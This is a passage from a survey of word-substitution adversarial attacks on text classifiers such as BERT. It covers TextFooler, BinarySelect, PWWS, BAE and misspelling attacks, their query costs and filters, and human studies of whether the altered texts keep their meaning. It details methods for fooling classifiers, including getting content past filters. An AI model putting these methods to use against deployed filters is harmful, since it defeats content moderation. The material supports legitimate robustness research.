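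The comparison covers a window of 15 words, and TextAttack's version skips it for shorter texts. An SNLI hypothesis has only about eight words, so the filter would rarely run. This may explain why removing the filter made little difference on SNLI in the paper's own test. BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI, while on MR it fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Jin and colleagues instead suggest that the sentence encoder is less sensitive to changes in short texts.

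TextAttack's part-of-speech filter is also looser than the one the paper describes, because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. This would allow one of the errors that Jin and colleagues list, in which "a man with headphones is biking" became "a man with headphones is motorcycle".

These settings also affect comparisons with other attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, Jin and colleagues report a success rate of 99.7%, slightly higher than that of Alzantot's genetic search. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often. They attribute TextFooler's higher published figures to looser filters. With tighter filters, its success rate was below 20%.

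### What the ranking costs

On an average IMDB review, TextFooler uses about 216 queries on the original text and the deletions, or 19% of the 1,134 queries in the whole attack. The share is about 13% for MR and 20% for fake news. Most queries test replacement candidates, up to 50 per word, so a ranking that needed no queries would reduce the total by at most about a fifth.

Ranking takes a larger share of the queries when each word has fewer candidate replacements. In *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, Ghosh and Rusert (2024) use synonyms from WordNet and change at most 15 words. Their standard attack on BERT takes 317 queries per IMDB review, and about two thirds of these are used to rank the words by deleting them one at a time.

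BinarySelect is an alternative that deletes half the text at once. The attacker tests the text without its first half, then without its second, and continues with the half whose deletion causes the larger drop in the classifier's confidence. In a text of n words, about log₂ n splits leave a single word, so finding it takes about 2·log₂ n queries. To find the next word, the attacker reuses the earlier scores, stored in a tree, and follows the most promising half not yet fully explored.

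For IMDB reviews, Ghosh and Rusert needed 17.2 queries on average to find one word and 57.0 to find ten, compared with 230.6 for deleting each word in turn. For AG News items, finding ten words took almost as many queries as deleting each word in turn (35.9 compared with 39.5).

The complete attacks on BERT also became weaker:

| Texts | Queries, one word at a time | Queries, BinarySelect | Accuracy after, one word at a time | Accuracy after, BinarySelect |
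| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 47.2% | 52.6% |
| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 54.4% | 70.0% |
| AG News | 125 | 127 | 62.6% | 64.4% |

On IMDB, BinarySelect used 45% fewer queries, but the success rate fell from about 44% to 28%. Dividing the average queries by the success rate gives roughly 710 queries per adversarial example for the standard ranking and 610 for BinarySelect, a reduction of only about 15%.

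BinarySelect can even need more queries than the standard ranking. When Ghosh and Rusert removed the limit on changed words and attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, BinarySelect used 526 queries per IMDB review, compared with 407 for the standard ranking. An attacker who needs most of the words has to query the classifier for all the splits as well as the single-word deletions.

In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) combine the two methods. Their Hybrid Select deletes large segments first, then switches to single words once a segment is at most 10% of the text. Another version starts by deleting whole sentences, which avoids cutting a sentence in half.

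On IMDB, starting with sentences and then splitting long ones into three reduced the average number of queries per successful attack on DistilBERT from 425 to 362, a saving of 15%. The success rate fell from 99% to 98%, and the share of words changed rose from 7% to 9%. The paper reports a saving of up to 25.82% and gives a drop from 484 to 362 as an example, but the 484 is for BinarySelect, not the usual word-by-word ranking.

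The reduction varies a lot between classifiers. With the same settings on IMDB, the average fell from 593 to 443 for GPT-2 but rose from 430 to 454 for Llama 3, a newer and larger model from Meta. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, word-level Hybrid Select reduced it from 50 to 38. Like Ghosh and Rusert, Belde and colleagues took their replacements from WordNet. TextFooler has longer lists of candidates, so the percentage reductions would probably be smaller for it.

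An attacker can also rank the words without querying the target. Liu, Lee and Cai (2021), in *An Attention Score Based Attacker for Black-box NLP Classifier*, trained a separate network on IMDB reviews and ranked words by its attention scores, the weights it gives to each word. After 15 rounds of replacement, the accuracy of one target, a recurrent network, fell only from 87.1% to 75.5%. The small drop suggests that words important to one classifier may matter less to another, though the attack differs from TextFooler in other ways too.

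Running the whole attack on a substitute classifier has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues' LSTM still correctly labelled 85.1% of the IMDB reviews they had altered to fool BERT.

### What deletion misses when words interact

Deleting one word at a time measures its effect while all the other words are still in place. Let D(S) be the drop in the probability of the original label when the attacker deletes every word in the set S. Two words i and j interact if

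D({i, j}) ≠ D({i}) + D({j})

Repetition can make important words look unimportant. The negative review that Alzantot and colleagues attacked used "terrible" three times. Some convolutional networks keep only the strongest match for each pattern of words. If one of those patterns matches "terrible", deleting one of the three may change nothing, because the other two still match. Each "terrible" would then have an importance near zero, and a minor word such as "kids" could rank higher.

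TextFooler can often recover because it keeps going down the list, though this takes extra queries and leads to unnecessary replacements. But it keeps a replacement only if the probability falls. If replacing the first "terrible" has no effect, TextFooler leaves the original word in place, and the same happens with the second and third. It therefore never tests the text with all three replaced, which would flip the label.

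Other words look more important than they are because their effects overlap. Suppose that a classifier labels a review negative mainly because of the phrase "hardly funny". Deleting "hardly" lowers the probability of that label by 0.6, deleting "funny" lowers it by 0.4, and deleting both also lowers it by 0.4 (again with invented numbers). The separate scores add up to 1.0, far more than the drop from deleting both words. Once the attacker has replaced one of them, the other may no longer belong near the top of the ranking, but TextFooler doesn't rank the words again.

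An attacker can't always exploit a word with high importance. A director's name, for example, might strongly influence a classifier but have no usable neighbours. TextFooler measures importance by deleting the word, but the attack replaces it with a synonym, which may affect the classifier differently.

Deleting several words together can reveal repetition, but it can also hide words with opposing effects. If one half of a review contains both "terrible" and "charming", their effects may cancel out, and BinarySelect will search the other half first. Ghosh and Rusert tested 1,000 IMDB reviews and found that BinarySelect's first ten words left out the word ranked highest by single deletion in 583 of them. The same happened in 255 of 1,000 AG News texts. These counts measure only disagreement between the two rankings, but attacks with BinarySelect are weaker, which suggests that the words it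 misses are often useful.

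## Whether the substitutions keep the meaning

An attack's success rate counts every text for which the classifier's label changed, even if the substitutions also changed the correct label. In their 2020 re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues showed the output of TextFooler and of Alzantot's genetic attack to paid readers and ran it through a grammar checker. Much of it failed to meet the standards claimed for the two attacks.

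### Four requirements

Morris and colleagues sort those standards into four requirements and illustrate a violation of each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Meaning.** The altered text must mean the same as the original. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this.
- **Grammar.** The changes must not introduce errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
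- **Overlap.** Few characters may change, which rules out heavy misspellings such as "5umm3r's".
- **No suspicion.** Readers must not notice that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806.

A substitution can keep a text's meaning but change its correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a text to be classified as modern or early modern English. Substitutions that change the meaning but keep the label are probably more common. Replacing "lunch" with "dinner" in an angry restaurant review changes what the review claims, but the review is still negative. Studies of these attacks disagree partly because some measure whether the meaning stays the same and others only whether the label does.

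### Asking about similarity or about meaning

Morris and colleagues object to studies that ask readers how "similar" two texts are, because texts that share most of their words look similar even if one contradicts the other. Researchers can easily end up asking this lenient question because Amazon Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made "Semantic Similarity" form, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

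They instead showed the two texts side by side, highlighted the differences, and asked readers whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that an acceptable text should average at least 4 ("agree"). Ten readers judged each of 100 successful texts for every combination of attack and data set.

TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 on average for preserving meaning and the genetic attack's scored 2.70, where 3 means "not sure". Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because of its sentence-similarity filter, which the genetic attack lacks. However, TextFooler also targeted BERT, while the genetic attack targeted an LSTM.

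The wording of the question put to judges probably affects their scores a great deal. Jin and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler's short film reviews 0.91 out of 1 for similarity. Reviews from the same data set scored 3.37 for preserved meaning, or about 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The gap is wide, though different judges and a different target classifier could explain some of it.

Ratings of individual texts are noisy. On average, about five of the ten readers picked the same answer, compared with a little under four if they had answered at random. An average over 100 texts is much more reliable than the score of a single text.

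### From a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike"

One positive film review said the film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT labelled the result negative.

"Motorbike" is the strangest replacement, but replacing "riveting" with "baffling" casts more doubt on whether the attack succeeded. A riveting film is good and a baffling one usually isn't, so "negative" may well be the correct label for the new text. Two other attacks that changed a review's meaning also count as successful. In one, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT went from 83.9% confidence in "negative" to 99.8% in "positive". In the other, "beautifully articulated" acting became "terribly jointed".

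The grammar checker was LanguageTool, a free program that relies mainly on hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Across 3,115 texts, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 in the originals to 294 in the altered versions. Wrong verb forms after words like "can't", as in "can't compares", rose from 25 to 328.

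Such errors could help readers detect an attack. Morris and colleagues mixed short reviews altered by TextFooler with unaltered ones and asked readers which were computer-altered. The readers flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals, an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### TFAdjusted and its human-set thresholds

TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, keeps the original search but lets readers' judgements determine the limits on similarity. They set the two thresholds in this order:

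1. Readers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing one with the other would, in general, preserve a sentence's meaning. From the average ratings at each level of cosine similarity, the researchers chose a minimum of 0.9 between a word and its replacement.
2. With that limit in place, they generated texts at minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and ten readers rated each of 100 texts per level. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning.

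TFAdjusted's minimum word cosine of 0.9 allows an angle of about 26 degrees between the vectors of a word and its substitute, compared with 60 degrees for the 0.5 minimum in TextFooler's released code. The two attacks' sentence thresholds aren't directly comparable, because TFAdjusted uses a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity. TFAdjusted also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds an error that wasn't in the original.

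| Texts | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

(MNLI is another collection of sentence pairs for inference. Readers did not rate either inference task.)

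The attacks' success rate fell from at least 85% to less than 15% on every task. The altered texts were better, but readers could still tell altered reviews from real ones with 58.8% accuracy. If they saw equal numbers of both, they flagged altered reviews about 18 percentage points more often than real ones, compared with 38 points for TextFooler.

Most of the drop in success comes from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other filters, success on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing the sentence filter raised success to 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 15.0%.

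With the filters fixed, they could also compare search methods fairly. These are the results against BERT on short film reviews:

| Filters | Search | Success rate | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic search succeeds more often under both sets of filters, but only by a few points and with at least 40 times as many queries. The filters make a difference of about 80 points.

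### How few candidates are synonyms

Stricter thresholds help only if good candidates score higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this by sorting candidates with WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items and collected 30 candidates for each word from three sources. Two of the sources use BERT to predict a word from its context, either with the original word hidden or with it visible. The table gives the average number of each kind among the 30:

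| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted vectors give the highest share of synonyms, but still little more than one neighbour in 30 is a synonym, usually for the wrong sense of the word. In a headline about a private team that "sets" a launch date, the neighbours of "private" include "soldier" and "undercover", those of "team" include "computer", and those of "sets" include "gambling" and "toys". TextFooler changed the headline to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

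Taking candidates from WordNet doesn't solve the problem. The PWWS attack does this but ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses. In a news item about politics, for example, it replaced "the world" with "the cosmos". Of the 26,600 words it replaced in AG News items, 75% received a synonym for the wrong sense and only 20% received a synonym for the right one. (An appendix to the paper gives 73% and 16% for the same number of replacements.)

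WordNet is a strict standard, though. Chiang and Lee count a candidate as valid only if it shares a WordNet entry with the original word in the right sense, and no human judges rated the large "everything else" group. The standard can also be too generous. In their own example, "I highly recommend it", they accept only "commend" as a replacement, but few people would write "I highly commend it".

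### Why cosine filters miss bad candidates

Chiang and Lee tested the filter on words by measuring how well a cosine threshold separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad candidate. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance level.

| Bad candidates | Separation from right-sense synonyms |
| --- | --- |
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
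| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms, wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the word | 0.433 |

The similarity threshold filters out antonyms well because counter-fitting pushed their vectors apart. It is poor at detecting substitutes that match the wrong sense of a word, since each word has only one vector for all its senses. It does worse than chance at rejecting other forms of the same word. "Enjoys" tends to be closer to "enjoy" than a real synonym is, so raising the threshold tends to remove synonyms before it removes "enjoys".

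The sentence filter has a different weakness. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each news item with substitutes of a single kind, such as synonyms or antonyms, and measured similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even after ten replacements with random common words, the average stayed around 0.80 or higher, while many attacks set their minimum at 0.85 or lower. Two encoders trained on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but at least one of them still couldn't distinguish synonyms for the word's intended sense from synonyms for its other senses.

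An attacker can also exploit this weakness deliberately. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the filters by replacing words with their antonyms while keeping sentence similarity as high as possible.

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) argue that sentence encoders can miss changes in meaning because of how they are trained. Much of that training consists of predicting text from its context, and "this movie is so good" fits the same contexts as "this movie is so bad". Word vectors place "east" close to "west" for the same reason. Their replacement encoder averages the sentence vectors of seven small text classifiers that were trained to distinguish such sentences.

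They then counted only the successes that people accepted. Five annotators rated each pair of texts from 1 to 4 for similarity of meaning, and a pair passed if its average rating was at least 2.5, the midpoint. Up to 70% of the adversarial examples failed even this lenient test. By this count, attacks using the new encoder succeeded 1.2 to 5.1 times as often as those using existing encoders. Much of the problem may therefore lie in the similarity measure rather than in the threshold. The comparison isn't fully independent of earlier work, because Herel and colleagues chose their seven classifiers by testing them on 400 text pairs that Morris's readers had labelled.

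### The case that BERT is robust

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the high success rates come mostly from feeding the classifier bad text. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp. The last two attacks take their candidates from BERT.

Paid workers judged individual word replacements rather than whole texts. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five rated each of another 100 replacements within a short passage. They rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

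| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5 in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree". PWWS scores more than a point lower when workers see the context, as one would expect if its synonyms often have the wrong sense. Workers can misunderstand even a question about meaning. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, until the researchers added a note that fitting the same context isn't enough.

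These ratings also show how strict the WordNet standard is. Chiang and Lee found that only 9% of TextFooler's replacements in AG News were synonyms of the original word in any of its senses, or other forms of the same word. Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted 24% on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews. Unless the Yelp replacements were far better, people accepted many words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms.

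To get from single replacements to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it scores above a chosen threshold. If q is the share of replacements that do, and p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, then

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has a 5.8% chance, and one that changes five has less than a 0.1% chance. The paper estimates that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. It therefore claims that between 96% and 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning.

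The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, as Hauser and colleagues acknowledge. They think the estimate is still generous, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each change alone. But good replacements may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. If half the texts had q = 0.48 and the other half q = 0, the average would still be 0.24, but 11.5% of attacks with two replacements would be valid instead of 5.8%. The true share could therefore be well above 4%, though probably still a small minority.

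TextFooler often replaces common words with rare ones. In AG News, the median replaced word appeared 736 times in the training texts, and the median replacement appeared 18 times. In Yelp reviews, the figures were 4,240 and 19. BERT classifiers thus seem to fail largely on words that barely appeared in their training data for the task. This explains the errors but doesn't fully excuse them, since a rare word can be a good synonym.

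### What one filter was hiding

Hauser and colleagues' strongest evidence may come from a test that needed no human judges. They changed TextFooler's sentence filter to compare each new text with the original rather than with the previous version, then raised the thresholds.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
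| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

As implemented, TextFooler's sentence filter lowers the attack's success rate against BERT by less than four points. Comparing the text with the original instead, at the same threshold, lowers it by another 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. Much of the attack's success therefore depended on letting the text move further from the original with each replacement.

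These figures don't establish that BERT is robust to valid substitutions, because the filters remove good replacements along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues themselves criticize TFAdjusted for this. A threshold set where readers agree on average excludes every acceptable replacement below it, and their own workers accepted some of those. A failed search also can't prove that no valid adversarial example exists.

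### Valid examples that survive

One reply to the critics is that tightening the filters never removes every valid adversarial example. TFAdjusted supports this, since it still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of texts, and readers rated the results at about 4. In one negative review, it changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", and BERT's label switched to "positive".

The surviving examples are less impressive than they first appear. BERT's confidence in its original label for that review was only 60.8%. Chiang and Lee also found that 43% of TFAdjusted's replacements in AG News were other forms of the same word, such as "oil marketed" for "oil market", while 14% were synonyms of any sense of the original word. This is to be expected, because a high cosine threshold favours such forms over synonyms.

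LanguageTool is meant to catch grammar errors but often misses them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to the wrong form, as in "Phelps winning the gold medal". LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per item. Morris and colleagues' report that 0% of TFAdjusted's texts contain new grammar errors therefore covers only errors that LanguageTool can detect.

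"Oil marketed" is not a valid example if the altered text must be grammatical. But the item is still about the same recall vote in Venezuela, so a classifier that changes its predicted topic has made a real mistake. People also make slips like this when they type quickly.

TFAdjusted also misses some valid adversarial examples. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which moved BERT from 99.1% confidence in "negative" to 86.6% in "positive". The new sentence is only slightly odd and hardly more positive about the film, but TFAdjusted found no adversarial example for that review. Its success rate can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate the number of valid examples.

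### Attackers who don't need good prose

Another reply is that many attackers don't care about style. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters an illegal PDF to get it past a filter. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can still understand it.

The largest human study discussed here offers some support. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine attacks. Participants labelled the sentiment of single texts and judged whether a computer had altered them. They later compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning was kept, from 1 to 4.

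| Texts | Correct sentiment | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov's greedy attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| Faster version of Alzantot's attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

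TextFooler's texts usually kept their sentiment, even though readers found most of them suspicious and thought the meaning had changed. Keeping the sentiment may be enough for a spammer or the uploader of the PDF, but not for the writer of a fake review, because a reader who suspects a computer was involved is unlikely to trust the review.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would give 28% of adversarial examples a different label. This overstates the effect of the attacks, because participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts. The difference is 17 points across all nine attacks, but only three for TextFooler. With about 210 judgements per attack, chance could easily have produced a three-point difference or hidden a larger one.

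The study covers only sentiment, in texts of at most 50 words, and deliberately includes as many heavily altered texts as lightly altered ones. Its results also add to the doubts about grammar checkers. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%.

A clumsy word substitution often leaves the sentiment of a complaint unchanged, but in fact-checking, changing one noun can make a true statement false. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a report on an entry in a competition to fool misinformation classifiers, gives an example in which "a professional athlete" became "a professional maid". In manual scoring, only 11% of the entry's adversarial examples preserved the meaning.

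*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports an even lower share of 7%, with 63% of texts changed in meaning and 30% nonsensical. All the texts came from a fact-checking task, and nearly all targeted a classifier trained on adversarial examples. The attack took its replacements from a language model and also deleted words, so the result is only weak evidence about neighbour substitution in particular. It shows how rarely an attack can preserve meaning when the correct label depends on exact facts.

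TextFooler's results show that readers can recognise a review's sentiment even when they think its meaning has changed. Yet some newer work still tests only whether readers assign the right label. For *LBA* (2026), an attack that needs only the classifier's final label, ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of altered film reviews. The paper cites their high accuracy as confirmation that the attack preserves the original meaning.

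Studies that require annotators to agree reject most automatically generated texts. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) gives the example of AdvGLUE, a widely used test set of adversarial texts. About 90% of the texts automatically generated for it either changed the meaning or left the annotators divided.

### Low success rates at scale

Even at a 5% success rate, an attacker who submits 10,000 texts would get about 500 past the classifier. An attacker who needs only one text to get through can write several drafts. If each had an independent 10% chance, 20 drafts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the classifier might detect the same content in every draft.

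Strict filters also increase the number of queries needed for each success. On short film reviews, dividing the average number of queries by the success rate gives about 85 queries per adversarial example for TextFooler and 256 for TFAdjusted, if the averages include failed attempts. Genetic search with TFAdjusted's filters needs about 37,000. Developers can run that many queries on their own classifiers, but an outside attacker would probably be noticed well before then.

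With the accuracies that Jin and colleagues reported, BERT mislabels about 14% of short film reviews without any attack, and TFAdjusted would add about nine percentage points to that error rate. For Yelp reviews, BERT's error rate is only 3%, so TFAdjusted would more than double it by adding about five points, even though the attack's success rate is just 5.3%.

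## Comparison with misspelling, thesaurus, language-model and paraphrase attacks

Nearest-neighbour attacks take replacements from word vectors. Other attacks misspell a word, replace it with a synonym from a thesaurus or a suggestion from a language model, or rewrite the whole sentence. Each method has its own typical mistake, which the table shows on a short complaint about a film, "The cast is weak and the plot drags". The altered versions are illustrations, not the output of real attacks.

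| Source | Altered text | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling | The cast is waek and the plot drags | A spell-checker can undo it |
| Nearest word vector | The cast is weak and the plot hauls | "Hauls" is close to "drags" but doesn't fit here |
| Thesaurus | The cast is weak and the patch drags | A patch is a plot of land |
| Sememes (units of meaning) | The crew is weak and the plot drags | The crew are different people |
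| Masked language model | The cast is strong and the plot drags | The new word fits but means the opposite |
| Paraphrase | The actors are poor and nothing happens for two hours | The new text adds a claim |

The attacks also differ in the access they need to the target. HotFlip needs gradients, while most of the others need only class probabilities, which they use to find the influential words, as TextFooler does. TextBugger has a white-box and a black-box version, according to *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025). A paraphrase needs no information about the target, although the attacker has to see the label to know whether it worked. Word substitution can also work from labels alone. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports a success rate of 51.5% for such an attack on short film reviews, with at most 100 queries per review.

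### Misspellings

DeepWordBug finds the words that most affect the classifier's score, then swaps two adjacent letters in each word, or replaces, deletes or inserts a letter. TextBugger makes similar edits, but it can also replace a whole word with a neighbour in GloVe, so it is partly a nearest-neighbour attack.

A classifier with a fixed vocabulary of whole words treats a misspelling such as "waek" as an unknown word. This has the same effect as deleting "weak" and can greatly reduce accuracy. *Breaking BERT* (2025) cites results in which DeepWordBug lowered accuracy from 99% to 40% on spam emails and from 87% to 26% on IMDB film reviews. Xu and colleagues left character changes out of their comparison of attacks because every misspelled word would have become unknown.

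Classifiers that read characters fail differently. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested one with the character version of HotFlip. In a news item about the township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in an item and needed 4.18% on average. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9.

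Ebrahimi and colleagues also found the nearest neighbours of misspelled words in the network's internal representations. When "talk" became "taln", the closest words by cosine were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". When "local" became "loral", they included "moral" and "coral". A misspelling can therefore affect this classifier like a swap for a real but unrelated word, while a person still reads the original.

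People cope well with such changes. In a test on 600 news items, half of them altered, readers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items. These changes affect meaning much less than most word substitutions do.

The main weakness of misspellings is that software can reverse them. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, run a spell-checker over each text before applying the rest of their defence. A spell-checker won't always restore the right word, though. "Loral" is one letter away from "local", "moral", "coral" and "loyal", so the spell-checker has to use the context to choose between them.

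Readers can also spot misspellings if they look for them. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, annotators who knew about the attack located DeepWordBug's misspellings with 96% accuracy but found TextFooler's synonyms harder to locate. Morris and colleagues' readers had less trouble spotting TextFooler's changes in one-sentence reviews, perhaps because an odd word stands out more in a short text.

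Readers can perceive every change to a text except some character changes. Roth and colleagues list attacks that insert zero-width characters or use look-alike letters. A program can remove the zero-width characters before classification.

### Thesaurus synonyms

PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") differs from TextFooler in taking its synonyms from WordNet and in how it orders the words. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, describe a word's score as the product of two changes in the classifier's output, one from replacing the word with an unknown-word marker and the other from replacing it with its best synonym.

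Suppose that hiding "weak" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.30, but replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by only 0.05. Hiding "drags" lowers the probability by 0.10, and replacing it with its best synonym lowers it by 0.20. PWWS multiplies the two drops for each word, which gives 0.015 for "weak" and 0.020 for "drags", so it starts with "drags". TextFooler would start with "weak" and might make a replacement that has little effect. However, PWWS has to test the synonyms of every word before it makes its first change.

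Chiang and Lee found that PWWS often picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a positive film review, in which PWWS changed "a good film" to "a commodity film" and "behind the camera" to "bum the camera". The replacements are synonyms of "good" and "behind" as nouns, but the review uses "good" as an adjective and "behind" as a preposition.

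Word vectors did no better on the same review. TextFooler changed "in front of" to "in newsweek of" and "camera" to "camcorder".

A thesaurus is also limited in size. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that WordNet has few synonyms for most words and none for many proper nouns. An attacker who uses it may find no replacement for the word that most affects the classifier's prediction.

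### Sememes and particle swarms

Zang and colleagues get more candidates from HowNet, a dictionary that labels each sense of a word with its sememes, the smallest units of meaning. HowNet covers over 100,000 English and Chinese words and uses about 2,000 sememes. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

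This rule avoids most antonyms, but it doesn't identify which sense of a word the sentence uses. Words with the same sememe labels can also differ in meaning, because 2,000 sememes can't capture every distinction between 100,000 words.

With more candidates per word, the number of possible texts grows quickly. Zang and colleagues search it with particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocking birds. The attacker keeps 60 versions of the text, each starting with one random substitution, and repeats these steps for up to 20 rounds:

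1. Record the best text that each version has reached so far, and the best that any version has reached. "Best" means the highest probability of the wrong label.
2. Stop if any version has the wrong label.
3. Move each version towards its own best text, then towards the best text overall, by copying some of their words. Early rounds favour a version's own best text, and later rounds favour the overall best.
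4. Make another random substitution with probability max(0, 1 − 2s), where s is the share of words already changed.

The last step limits unnecessary changes. A version with 20% of its words changed has a 60% chance of another random substitution, and that chance falls to zero when half the words have been changed. The search is thorough but takes a lot of computation, because it tests many substitutions for every version in every round.

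### Words from a masked language model

BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, so it can generate replacements that fit the sentence. BAE hides the word being replaced and uses BERT's predictions for the gap. BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, which keeps the predictions closer to the original word.

A language model can suggest a substitute that fits the context but changes the meaning. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, give the example "I love this movie". If "love" is hidden, BERT may predict "hate" or "dislike", because nothing in the rest of the sentence rules them out. Plain word vectors have the same problem, which counter-fitting addresses, but BERT has no equivalent of counter-fitting.

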